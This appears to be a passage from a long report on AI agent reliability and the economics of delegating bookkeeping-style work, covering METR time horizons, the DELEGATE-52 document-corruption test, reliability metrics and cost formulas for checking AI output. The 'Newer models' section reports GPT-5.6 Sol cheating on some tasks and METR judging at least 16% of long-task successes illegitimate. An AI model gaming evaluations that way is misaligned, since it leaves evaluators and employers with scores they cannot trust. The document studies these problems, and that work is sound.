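Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes with task length. If the risk is constant within each task, the share of one-hour tasks on which two attempts both succeed should equal the success rate on equally difficult two-hour tasks, because both involve two hours of work. If the share is higher, the risk rises with length. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model for which the risk clearly falls. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising risk.

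This second finding is fragile. In METR's newer data, it held for three of the five leading models that had runs from separate batches, and for none of the ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed. A rising risk could also mean only that tasks get harder for AI systems faster than they get longer for people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) shows that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Zhao's preprint needs independent checking because it has one author, who reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation. The safest conclusion is that there is no good evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it goes on.

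Success rates of 50% or 80% are also too low for most unchecked delegation. A firm might want 99%, but METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, for example, no agent could reach 99%.

Estimates of the 99% horizon vary widely with the curve used. For Mythos Preview, Ord's original model gives 15 minutes, while extending METR's curve gives about three and a half minutes. Ord reports that Hamilton's curve puts such horizons at a twentieth of what METR's type of curve predicts, and that it is unclear from the data which is right. He calls these horizons deeply uncertain. A firm that needs 99% reliability therefore has to count errors in its own work, where it can collect enough cases.

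In METR's fit, horizons double about every 129 days. If that rate held at every success level, a firm would have to wait a little over two years in Ord's model, or almost three on METR's curve for Mythos Preview, for the 99% horizon to reach today's 50% horizon.

### Newer models and real work

More recent models are hard to place on METR's scale. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, cheated on some tasks, so its 50% horizon depends on how one scores those runs. Metavert gives METR's three results: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers none of them robust. In a separate review of tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes to be illegitimate. An employer who looked only at the final score would have accepted them all.

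The full title of METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

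TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's figures from its own research work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of such tasks without human intervention, and 35% of those that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Under Ord's original model, doubling a task's length would reduce a 46% success rate to 21%, so success fell more slowly than he first predicted, as it does in METR's data. But the longer tasks may also have been of an easier kind, since success varied with the type of work. Agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing software for running finished models.

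These rates are lower than METR's. An agent that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours has a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, whereas METR estimated 17 hours for Mythos Preview half a year earlier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on data from OpenAI and Google, concludes that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work, and that the gap between the two is growing.

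Part of the gap comes from different standards. OpenAI's figure excludes every task in which a person stepped in. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR reports that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result. METR also bases its human task times on people who are new to the work, as a freelancer would be. A bookkeeper who has closed the same firm's accounts for ten years may need only one hour for a "two-hour task" on METR's scale. METR's horizons are therefore more useful for comparing models than for deciding how long a firm can leave an agent alone.

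### What happens to a document after twenty edits

The METR and OpenAI data don't show errors building up, because they record only whether each task succeeded in the end. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) followed the same documents through a long series of edits, using a test called DELEGATE-52.

One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The researchers ask a language model to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, they give it those files and ask it to merge them into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the merged ledger has the same content as the original, so the researchers can check for errors without writing an answer key.

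A pair of edits like this is a round trip and counts as two interactions. The researchers then start another round trip from whatever the model returned, for example by having it convert the amounts into euros and back. After ten round trips, or 20 interactions, with no human corrections, they compare the final document with the original. The model also receives related files it doesn't need, such as the organisation's expense policy, because a real folder would contain them too.

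Ordinary text comparison would penalise harmless changes, so the researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each kind of document. The program for recipes breaks the text into ingredients, steps and tips, which make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. The test has 310 sets of documents and tasks from 52 fields, including subtitles, crystallography, music notation and programming. A model could get a perfect score by leaving every document untouched, so the researchers also checked that the models attempted the edits.

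Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. After 20 interactions, the models had lost an average of 50% of the content, and the three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost an average of 25%. The researchers call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it still scores at least 98% at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 19, was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. Python programming was the main exception, with 17 models meeting the standard.

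Four OpenAI models all did worse when given simple tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Their scores fell by six points on average, and GPT-5.4's fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models often rewrote files by hand instead of writing a program to change them, and they had more text to keep track of.

Document length made a much larger difference. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but only 60% of those ten times as long. Removing the irrelevant files raised its usual score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Splitting, merging and classifying caused more damage than small local changes. A firm can therefore foresee some of the risk from the job itself. Reorganising a long ledger, for example, is much riskier than correcting a supplier's name in a short one.

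### Steady losses or sudden ones

The losses did not compound as the simple formula predicts. A model that keeps 96.8% of a document in each round trip should have 72% left after ten, but Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 80.9%. The table compares the prediction with the result for the three best models. Its last column shows how many runs had at least one critical failure, which Laban and colleagues define as a loss of ten points or more in a single round trip.

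| AI system | Score after 1 round trip | Predicted after 10 | Measured after 10 | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

Few documents got slightly worse with every edit, although the averages give that impression. In most round trips the models changed almost nothing, but then a single round trip lowered the score by 10 to 30 points or more. These critical failures account for about 80% of all the damage. Half of the runs with Opus 4.6 had no critical failures. Since such failures caused 86% of its total loss of 27 points, the other half must have lost about 47 points each to them.

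This pattern may explain why the simple formula was too pessimistic. If some documents are fragile, they break in the first few round trips and lower the early scores, while the sturdy ones survive all ten. The researchers also reused many edits, and a repeated edit can't delete a paragraph that is already gone. But the damage continued when they extended the test to 100 interactions. GPT-5.4's score fell to 59%, though the losses were smaller in the second half.

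Sudden losses are worse for a manager than gradual ones with the same average. If every edit did a little damage, she could check the ledger after two edits and estimate its state after twenty. When losses are sudden, she can learn little from two good edits. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after the first round trip but ended at 48.3% and 64.1%. A short trial would have given a firm no reason to choose Kimi K2.5, even though it ended with the higher score.

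The kind of damage also changes as models improve. Weaker models mostly delete content, whereas the strongest mostly keep it but introduce errors, which are harder to notice. A bookkeeper may notice that a ledger has 40 fewer entries than yesterday, but she is less likely to notice that 40 reimbursements are now under the wrong name.

Microsoft published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* as a clarification after the paper attracted attention. The note describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool that does not measure a model's overall ability, whether the model did the task the user wanted, or whether the user was satisfied. It puts the loss for strong models at 19% to 34%, which matches the scores of the best five, and the average loss in Python at under 1%. It also warns that the experiment's simple tools do not represent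 commercial products, which can add verification, specialised software and human oversight.

These are fair points, but the first also gives a reason for concern. A model might carry out each edit to the user's satisfaction and still damage something elsewhere in the file, which a satisfied user would miss. The claim about commercial products is plausible, because a program that compares the totals before and after each edit would catch many of the errors in a ledger. But Microsoft sells such products, and the note contains no measurements of how much they reduce the losses. An organisation can avoid part of the problem by keeping the original and having the agent produce each new version from it, so that one bad edit does not carry over into the next version.

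The scores are also probably out of date. GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%. The models that led the Remote Labor Index in November 2026 are newer than all 19 tested here and may well lose less. The finding that a short trial can hide later failures depends less on the particular model, but only repeating the experiment would confirm that it still holds.

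### Measuring reliability separately from success

Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average success rate doesn't show whether failures are predictable enough for people and agents to divide the work. If an agent fails on 40 of 400 invoices and the bookkeeper can identify those 40 in advance, she can do them herself, but if the failures are random, she has to check all 400.

Some agent failures seem to recur on the same tasks, while others vary between attempts. METR ran GPT-5 several times on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports that across METR's data, all attempts by the same model at the same task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly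 60% expected if attempts were independent. Much of the failure therefore depends on the task, so a firm could in principle learn which tasks not to delegate.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University turned this concern into 12 measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness, for example, is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks but only 60% after someone rewords the instructions, it scores 0.75. Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how bad the consequences are. The researchers leave it out of their overall score because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

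To measure consistency of outcome, they run each task five times and calculate

1 − s² / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of runs that succeed and s² is the variance between runs. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) They then average over all tasks. If the five runs agree, s² is zero and the task scores 1. An agent that always fails gets the same full mark as one that always succeeds, which is deliberate, since the measure is meant to be independent of ability.

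The formula distinguishes only between tasks on which all five runs agree and tasks with mixed results. Because each run either succeeds or fails, s² is 1.25 times p(1 − p) for every mixed task. All mixed tasks therefore get the same score of −0.25, or presumably 0, since the researchers describe all their scores as lying between 0 and 1. A task with four successes in five runs scores no higher than one with three. The measure is in effect the share of tasks on which all runs agree, which is easy to understand but doesn't show how often an inconsistent agent fails.

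For calibration, which belongs to predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is. They sort the answers into groups of similar confidence and calculate

1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|,

where n_b is the number of tasks in a group, N the total number, y_b the group's actual success rate and c_b its average confidence. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence in 60 reconciliations and gets 54 of them right, which is a perfect match. It reports 80% confidence in another 40 and gets only 24 right, or 60%. The second group is off by 0.2 and makes up 0.4 of the tasks, so the agent scores 1 − 0.08 = 0.92.

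Even a well-calibrated agent's confidence may not show which of its answers are wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence every time and succeeds 80% of the time scores a perfect 1 for calibration, but its confidence doesn't help the bookkeeper decide which fifth of the work to redo. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. Any rule that accepts work based on the agent's confidence depends on discrimination.

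### Whether reliability is improving

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 research questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the remaining 26. They also reworded the instructions, renamed and reordered data fields, and deliberately made some of the agent's tools fail.

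Over 18 months of new models, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with a moderate gain in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run, even when the researchers set randomness to zero where they could. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. The agents coped well with broken tools but had trouble when requests were reworded. A manager who phrases a request differently is therefore a greater risk than the crashes and lost connections that a firm might spend its testing time on.

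The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which would still be a problem for an accounts department. Calibration, meaning how closely a model's confidence matches its overall accuracy, improved markedly, especially in Anthropic's models. Discrimination, meaning how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved in customer service but mostly got worse on GAIA's open-ended questions.

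The comparison with accuracy has several limitations. The overall score is an equally weighted average of three very different qualities, and another weighting could produce a steeper or flatter trend. Most models already handled broken tools and changed data formats nearly perfectly, so that part of the score had little room to rise. There were 26 customer-service tasks, so each one counts for almost four percentage points. An AI system, which makes errors of its own, judged the safety violations. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so it cannot show whether the models of 2026 have caught up.

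The low consistency in this study seems to conflict with the 83% agreement in METR's data, probably because of the choice of tasks. METR's tasks range from a few seconds of human work to more than a day, so many are far too easy or far too hard for a given model, which gets the same result every time. Results vary most on tasks near the limit of what the agent can do. A firm that gives its agents harder work as the models improve will tend to stay near that limit, so its agents may remain inconsistent however capable they become.

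A firm can find out how its agent fails by running it several times on months whose books are already closed and audited. If the agent gets foreign invoices wrong in every run, the bookkeeper can take over those invoices. If it gets different invoices wrong each time, the runs will disagree, and she can start by checking the disagreements. Errors are hardest to foresee when the agent makes the same mistake in every run, on invoices that have nothing obvious in common. The runs will agree and the agent may well report high confidence, so only an audit reveals the error, and next month's invoices won't have been audited yet.

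## At what error rate does delegation pay?

The firm has to decide how to reconcile next month's invoices before anyone can audit them. The bookkeeper could do it herself, the agent could do it unchecked, or the agent could do it and she could check the result. To compare these options, the firm can estimate the average cost of each, including the cost of uncaught errors.

Let C_h be the cost of having a person do the task and C_a the cost of having the AI do it. Their error rates are e_h and e_a, and L is the loss per error. Checking the AI's work costs C_v and catches a share d of its errors, the detection rate. If the check finds an error, a person redoes the task. The expected costs are:

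- By hand: C_h + e_h L
- Unchecked: C_a + e_a L
- Checked: C_a + C_v + e_a d (C_h + e_h L) + e_a (1 − d) L

The firm pays C_a and C_v on every checked task. The next term covers errors that the check catches, including the cost of paying a person to redo the task and the risk that they also get it wrong. The last term covers errors that the check misses.

### An invented example

Suppose that reconciling one supplier's account costs €100 when a bookkeeper does it by hand and €2 when an AI agent does it, and that checking the agent's work costs €20. The bookkeeper gets 3% of accounts wrong and the agent 10%. These figures are invented.

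If checks catch 80% of the agent's errors, the expected cost in euros is 100 + 0.03L by hand, 2 + 0.1L unchecked and 30 + 0.0224L checked, where L is the cost of an error. Unchecked delegation is cheapest if an error costs less than about €361, and checked delegation is cheapest above that. Work by hand is never cheapest, because checked delegation costs less to carry out and leaves fewer errors (2.24% compared with the bookkeeper's 3%).

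If checks catch only half of the errors, checked delegation costs 27 + 0.0515L. Unchecked delegation is then cheapest when L is below about €515, checked delegation is cheapest between about €515 and €3,395, and work by hand is cheapest above that. The weaker check leaves errors in about 5% of accounts, so paying the bookkeeper to do the whole job is worthwhile when errors are expensive enough.

The agent makes more than three times as many errors as the bookkeeper, yet the firm should delegate to it in most of these cases.

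### Why no single error rate settles the matter

The formulas also show how low the AI's error rate must be. A check costs C_v every time, and each error it catches saves L but adds the cost of redoing the task. Unchecked delegation is therefore cheaper than checked delegation when

e_a < C_v / (d × ((1 − e_h)L − C_h)).

If L is so small that the bracket is zero or negative, checking never pays. The table uses the costs and the bookkeeper's error rate from the example and shows the AI error rates at which the cheapest choice changes. Checked delegation is cheapest between the two limits.

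| Loss per error | Checks catch 80%: unchecked cheapest below | Checks catch 80%: by hand cheapest above | Checks catch 50%: unchecked cheapest below | Checks catch 50%: by hand cheapest above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | any error rate | never | any error rate | never |
| €1,000 | 2.9% | 35.5% | 4.6% | 19.1% |
| €10,000 | 0.26% | 16.3% | 0.42% | 7.3% |
| €100,000 | 0.026% | 13.7% | 0.041% | 6.0% |

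An agent with a 4% error rate should work unchecked if each error costs €100. If each error costs €1,000, the firm should use a check that catches 80% of errors, but not the weaker check, which would cost more than it saves. At €10,000 per error, either check saves more than it costs.

According to the table, a firm with good checks should delegate to an agent that gets 13% of accounts wrong, even when an error costs €100,000. This odd result arises because the formulas compare checked AI work with unchecked human work. If a colleague also checks the bookkeeper's accounts, for €20 and with the same 80% detection rate, checked human work costs 122.4 + 0.00672L. At the agent's earlier error rate of 10%, checked human work is the cheapest choice once an error costs more than about €5,900. Many firms already require a second signature on large payments, so it is often fairer to compare AI work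 with checked human work.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for single fields that software reads from a document. Review is worth its cost when the probability that the field is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where c is the cost of review, L is the cost of an error and r is the chance that the field is still wrong after review. Suppose review costs €1 and leaves 0.5% of fields wrong. If a wrong payment amount costs €200, review is worthwhile for every amount that is less than 99% likely to be correct. If a wrong telephone number costs €10, the threshold is 89.5%. A firm that applies one confidence threshold to the whole invoice will therefore check too many telephone numbers or too few amounts.

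In a worked example from *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), a lender handles 1,000 credit applications a month and its AI system fails on 3% of them. With almost no human review, 85% of the failures cause harm, or 25.5 incidents a month. If people review every approval above $10,000, 15% of the failures cause harm, or 4.5 incidents a month. At $50,000 per incident, the expected monthly loss falls from $1.275 million to $225,000, although the system's failure rate is the same. The 85% and 15% figures are assumptions, so the example isn't evidence that review works this well.

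A firm can also pay for a better AI system. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put a dollar price on mistakes, delays and unanswered questions. On difficult maths problems, slower "reasoning" models were the better choice when a mistake cost more than one cent. They recommend using the most powerful model for meaningful work, because errors probably cost far more than running the model. In the accounts example, a model that costs €10 instead of €2 and halves the error rate to 5% is worth buying for unchecked work if an error costs more than €160.

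### What checking costs in practice

The appendix to OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) uses measured times in a calculation equivalent to the formula for checked delegation, but in hours instead of euros and assuming a perfect check. It adds the AI's working time, an expert's review time and, if the AI's version isn't good enough, the full time needed to do the task by hand.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how much time experts save by delegating to GPT-5. The average task took an expert 404 minutes by hand, while review took 109 minutes, or 27% as long. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, and experts preferred its work 39% of the time. If they redo the other 61% by hand, the average task takes 360 minutes, a speedup of only 1.12 times. Even if every draft were acceptable, the speedup would be at most 3.6 times, because each draft would still take 109 minutes to review. OpenAI's claim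 that such models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts counts only the model's own time.

The 39% is out of date. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4, which gives a factor of about 2.2 in the same calculation if review takes as long as before. This is still a rough guide because some work that loses the comparison is good enough to use. *GDPval* also leaves out the time supervisors spend reviewing human work, which makes delegation look less attractive than it is.

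Checking takes less effort if the reviewer knows where to look. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four models on six kinds of document work from financial services. When the AI gave only its answers, the reviewer had no basis for skipping any of them. When it also cited its sources and stated its confidence, the reviewer could skip about half, and in 17 of 20 set-ups no more than 1% of the results were still wrong. Ahuja concludes that AI can be worth using even with full review if checking takes much less effort than doing the work, as with copying fixed details out of a contract, but not if checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision.

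The cost of delegating also includes explaining the task. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that even perfect automatic checking would not remove this cost, because a test that rejects a wrong answer doesn't show what the right one is. If the bookkeeper spends €30 of her time explaining an unusual account to the agent, C_a is €32 instead of €2.

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas use the average loss per error, which is hard to estimate when a few errors cost far more than the rest. Suppose that 999 errors in 1,000 cost €50 and one costs €1 million. The average is about €1,050, so the firm in the example with good checks should check the AI's work. But a firm that has seen 200 errors has an 82% chance of having seen only €50 errors, in which case it would estimate the average loss at €50 and stop checking. Faulty trading software cost the trading firm Knight Capital, which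 *Quantifying Automation Risk* also discusses, more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012.

Correlated errors cause a similar problem. If an agent gets 10% of 1,000 payments wrong independently, the firm can expect about 100 wrong payments. If every copy of the agent instead shares one misunderstanding that has a 10% chance of affecting all the payments this month, the average is the same, but the firm faces either no wrong payments or 1,000. It might survive 100 but go bankrupt over 1,000. That many errors at once would also overwhelm the people checking the payments.

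Some of the harm from errors falls on people outside the firm. If an error costs the firm €300 and its customers €700, the firm's expected cost is €32 without checking and €37 with it, so the firm saves money by not checking. But the combined expected cost to the firm and its customers is €102 without checking and €52 with it. Legal liability can shift some of the customers' loss back to the firm.

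Delegation can also become more expensive over time, because a bookkeeper who stops reconciling accounts may get worse at spotting errors in them. If each error loses the firm €5,000, checked delegation costs €142 when she catches 80% of errors but €285 when she catches 50%, which is more than the €250 it used to cost to do the work by hand. Her own error rate may also have risen by then, so returning to manual work could cost more than €250.

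Delaying delegation also costs money. If each error costs only €100, a firm that keeps 400 accounts a month with the bookkeeper while it decides whether to delegate spends €36,400 a month more than it needs to. When errors are expensive, however, a firm needs time to collect enough evidence to stop checking. By Lijo's rule, it can be 95% confident that checking is unnecessary after auditing about 3/r tasks without finding an error, where r is the acceptable error rate. With an 80% detection rate, that is about 103 accounts if an error costs €1,000 and about 1,150 if it costs €10,000.

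Until then, the firm has to act on a guess about the AI's error rate, and guessing too low can do more damage than guessing too high. In Lijo's model of checking, finding an error takes five minutes on average. If the AI makes errors often, a worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of the true one loses 33.5 minutes per task, counting the harm from missed errors. A worker who believes it is ten times the true rate loses only seven minutes, all on unnecessary checking. This supports checking more than seems necessary at first. It is a weaker argument against delegating at all, because both workers delegate.

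### When the worker gains and the employer loses

The analysis so far has assumed that a single decision-maker bears all the costs. Huang and colleagues quantify the case in which a worker chooses how much to delegate and check, while her employer bears most of the loss. If the worker finds an error, she redoes the task.

In the paper's default example, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The employer gains 14 from success and loses 12 from failure, and gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight she does. She succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Suppose the effort of doing the task herself subtracts 2.5 from her payoff, delegating it subtracts nothing, and she can't detect any of the AI's errors. The table shows the expected payoffs for the worker and the employer.

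| | Worker | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0 | 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75 |
| Unchecked delegation | 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1 | 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9 |

The worker knows exactly how good the AI is and still delegates more than her employer would want. The AI's lower success rate lowers her payoff by 1.4, but she saves 2.5 in effort. The employer loses 2.6 from the lower success rate and gains only 0.75 from her saved effort.

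If the task takes the bookkeeper 1.3 units of effort, she does all of it by hand, and if it takes 1.5, she delegates all of it. She never splits it, because each additional bit of delegation is worth the same to her, so if delegating the first bit is worthwhile, delegating the rest is too. Her employer would want her to delegate without checking the output only if the task took her more than about 8.7 units. Two bookkeepers of almost equal speed could therefore work in completely different ways, and their manager would see a sudden drop in quality without any obvious cause.

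The payoff from delegation depends heavily on how well the worker can check the AI's output, which Huang and colleagues rate from 0 to 1. With the task still costing her 2.5, a worker whose ability is below about 0.18 doesn't check, although she would find some errors if she did. With an ability of 1, she catches 58% of the AI's errors and the task succeeds 80% of the time, more often than if she or the AI worked alone. The employer's payoff is then about 8.5, compared with 6.75 when she does the work by hand. The same AI system therefore makes a good checker more valuable to the firm and a poor one less valuable.

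### Remedies that can backfire

A better AI system can make the employer worse off. In one example, a faster worker needs only 1 unit of effort to do the task and can't detect errors. With the default AI, which succeeds 65% of the time, she works by hand and the employer's payoff is 7.2. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, delegating becomes worthwhile for her, but the AI is still worse at the task than she is, so the employer's payoff falls to 6.2.

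Huang and colleagues find that training a worker to check the AI's output is usually the cheapest way to bring her up to the employer's standard. But a little training can leave the employer worse off than none. If the same fast worker's checking ability rises from zero to just over 0.35, she switches from working by hand to delegating with checks, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to about 7.0. More training would raise the payoff above 7.2.

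The employer could also give the worker a larger share of the benefit when a task succeeds. A transfer of 1 leads some workers who were close to the threshold to do the task themselves. The worker in the table still prefers unchecked delegation, so paying her more lowers the employer's payoff from 4.9 to 4.25.

The remaining proposal is to pay workers for checking itself, if the employer can observe it. In the example, this leads more workers to check and reduces the number whose delegation harms the employer, though the effect depends on the workers' ability. In a real office, the employer can usually observe only the time a reviewer spends or the boxes she ticks. A firm that pays for ticked boxes may get more of them without catching more errors. One solution is to plant known errors in the AI's work and reward reviewers for finding them.

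### Testing the theory

Huang and colleagues presented their model at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but it remains mostly untested. They fit it to one clinician's diagnoses of 38 chest X-rays, and describe this as an illustration of how to use the model, not a test. The clinician matched the experts on every condition in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, a difference of two patients.

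The model also covers one worker and one task at a time. It assumes that her checking ability never improves with practice or fades from lack of it, and that she never rejects a correct answer from the AI. The researchers removed such rejections, which made up 4.9% of cases, from the X-ray data. The switches remain abrupt when the researchers relax several other assumptions, such as that every task is equally hard, although a small additional cost of delegating makes the change more gradual.

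Lijo tested how much checking an AI system, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did as a reviewer. It received short briefs with nine figures from company accounts. Some briefs contained one deliberate mistake. Under its instructions, looking up a figure took 3 minutes and missing a mistake lost 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs had a mistake. The reviewer checked either everything or nothing in 96% of cases. When the known share of briefs with a mistake was 2%, it usually checked nothing, and at 10% or more it always checked everything.

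In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs had a mistake, but the reviewer's instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, none did. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. A firm that sets up an AI reviewer should therefore be careful what it tells the reviewer about the quality of the work.

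The sudden switch resembles the jumps in Huang and colleagues' model, but it is weak support for the model. The reviewer was doing the arithmetic in its instructions, which assigned it the full cost of a missed mistake, so the conflict of interest that drives the model was absent.

Lijo re-analyses a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got the answer right. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. Dividing the time saved by the increase in the error rate gives about 47 minutes, so AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less time than that to correct. Few clients would accept that trade-off. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have sensibly made little effort in an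 experiment where mistakes had almost no consequences for them. The published data can't separate these explanations, but an experiment that varied the penalty for mistakes could. It would also test Huang and colleagues' model.

### Is checking the scarce resource?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that the cost of automating work is falling fast with cheaper computing, while the cost of verifying it falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, the amount of work people can check becomes the limit on useful output. The danger is greatest for work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm may profit from releasing such work unchecked because outsiders bear part of the risk.

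They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. People learn to recognise a bad reconciliation by doing hundreds of them, and AI systems are taking over the routine work on which juniors used to learn. They don't see having one AI check another as an easy solution, because the two may share blind spots. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer corrected the mistake every time it looked up a line that exposed it. But these were planted errors, such as swapped digits, so the result is weak evidence that a reviewer would catch misunderstandings that both systems share.

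This is a theory, and its central assumption is open to challenge. Human time limits how much people can check by hand, but a program can compare thousands of invoice totals with bank payments for almost nothing. Ahuja's results also show that better information can halve the amount a person has to check. Catalini and colleagues themselves call for heavy investment in tools that make checking cheaper. How fast the cost of checking can fall will differ between kinds of work and has to be measured.

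Lijo's model supports part of their argument. In it, a worker who knows the AI's error rate keeps checking until a remaining error is too unlikely to be worth looking for. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if missed, the worker misses errors in about 0.85% of tasks, whether the AI makes them in 2% or 20%. A better AI system makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. Making errors easier to find does improve accuracy. The constant 0.85% depends on how the chance of finding an error grows with checking time, and the experiment couldn't test it because nine lookups always found the mistake.

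Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, are more optimistic about the burden of checking. In their model, a firm can let AI carry out several steps in a row and have a person check only the last result. For example, AI might fetch data, analyse them and draft a report, and a data scientist would review only the report. The firm makes only one check however many steps come before it, so to avoid interrupting the chain it may delegate even a step that a person would do better.

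In a hypothetical task, each of three steps costs €100 to do by hand, and a check costs €20 and catches every error. A reviewer who checks each step redoes only the steps that failed, but one who checks only the final result has to redo all three if it is wrong. When the AI gets each step right 95% of the time, checking and repairs cost an average of €75 with three checks and about €63 with one. At 90%, they cost €90 with three checks and about €101 with one. The two approaches cost the same at about 92.5%, so a small improvement in the AI around that rate could lead the firm to remove two of its three checks at once.

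Demirer and colleagues find patterns in real work that fit this account. The steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other, and similar steps are more likely to go to AI in workflows where AI also does the neighbouring steps. However, the data don't measure checking, and the patterns could have other causes, such as neighbouring steps using the same software.

The two theories differ on whether checking gets harder as the AI does more of the work. Demirer and colleagues assume that reviewing the report takes the same effort whether AI wrote only the text or also did the analysis. This is reasonable for a bank reconciliation, where the final balance either matches the bank's figure or doesn't. It is much less plausible for an estimate of how many customers will fail to pay, because a wrong assumption in the second step can produce a believable total, and the bookkeeper would have to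 go back through the steps to find the error.

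## Does human review catch the errors?

The examples of checked delegation assumed that a reviewer catches 50% or 80% of an AI system's errors. Researchers have tested this assumption by showing people incorrect machine output and counting how often they reject it. Detection rates range from about 14% to about 75%, depending on the task, the reviewer and how convincing the output looks.

### Why people accept wrong advice

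Psychologists attribute much of this to automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites Skitka and colleagues' explanation that people who see an automated cue put less effort into looking for other information and thinking through what they already have. A bookkeeper who sees "matched" beside an invoice may not open the order, and so miss a wrong quantity. The article also cites a study of heart traces in which clinicians accepted the computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases.

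Other reviewers did much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

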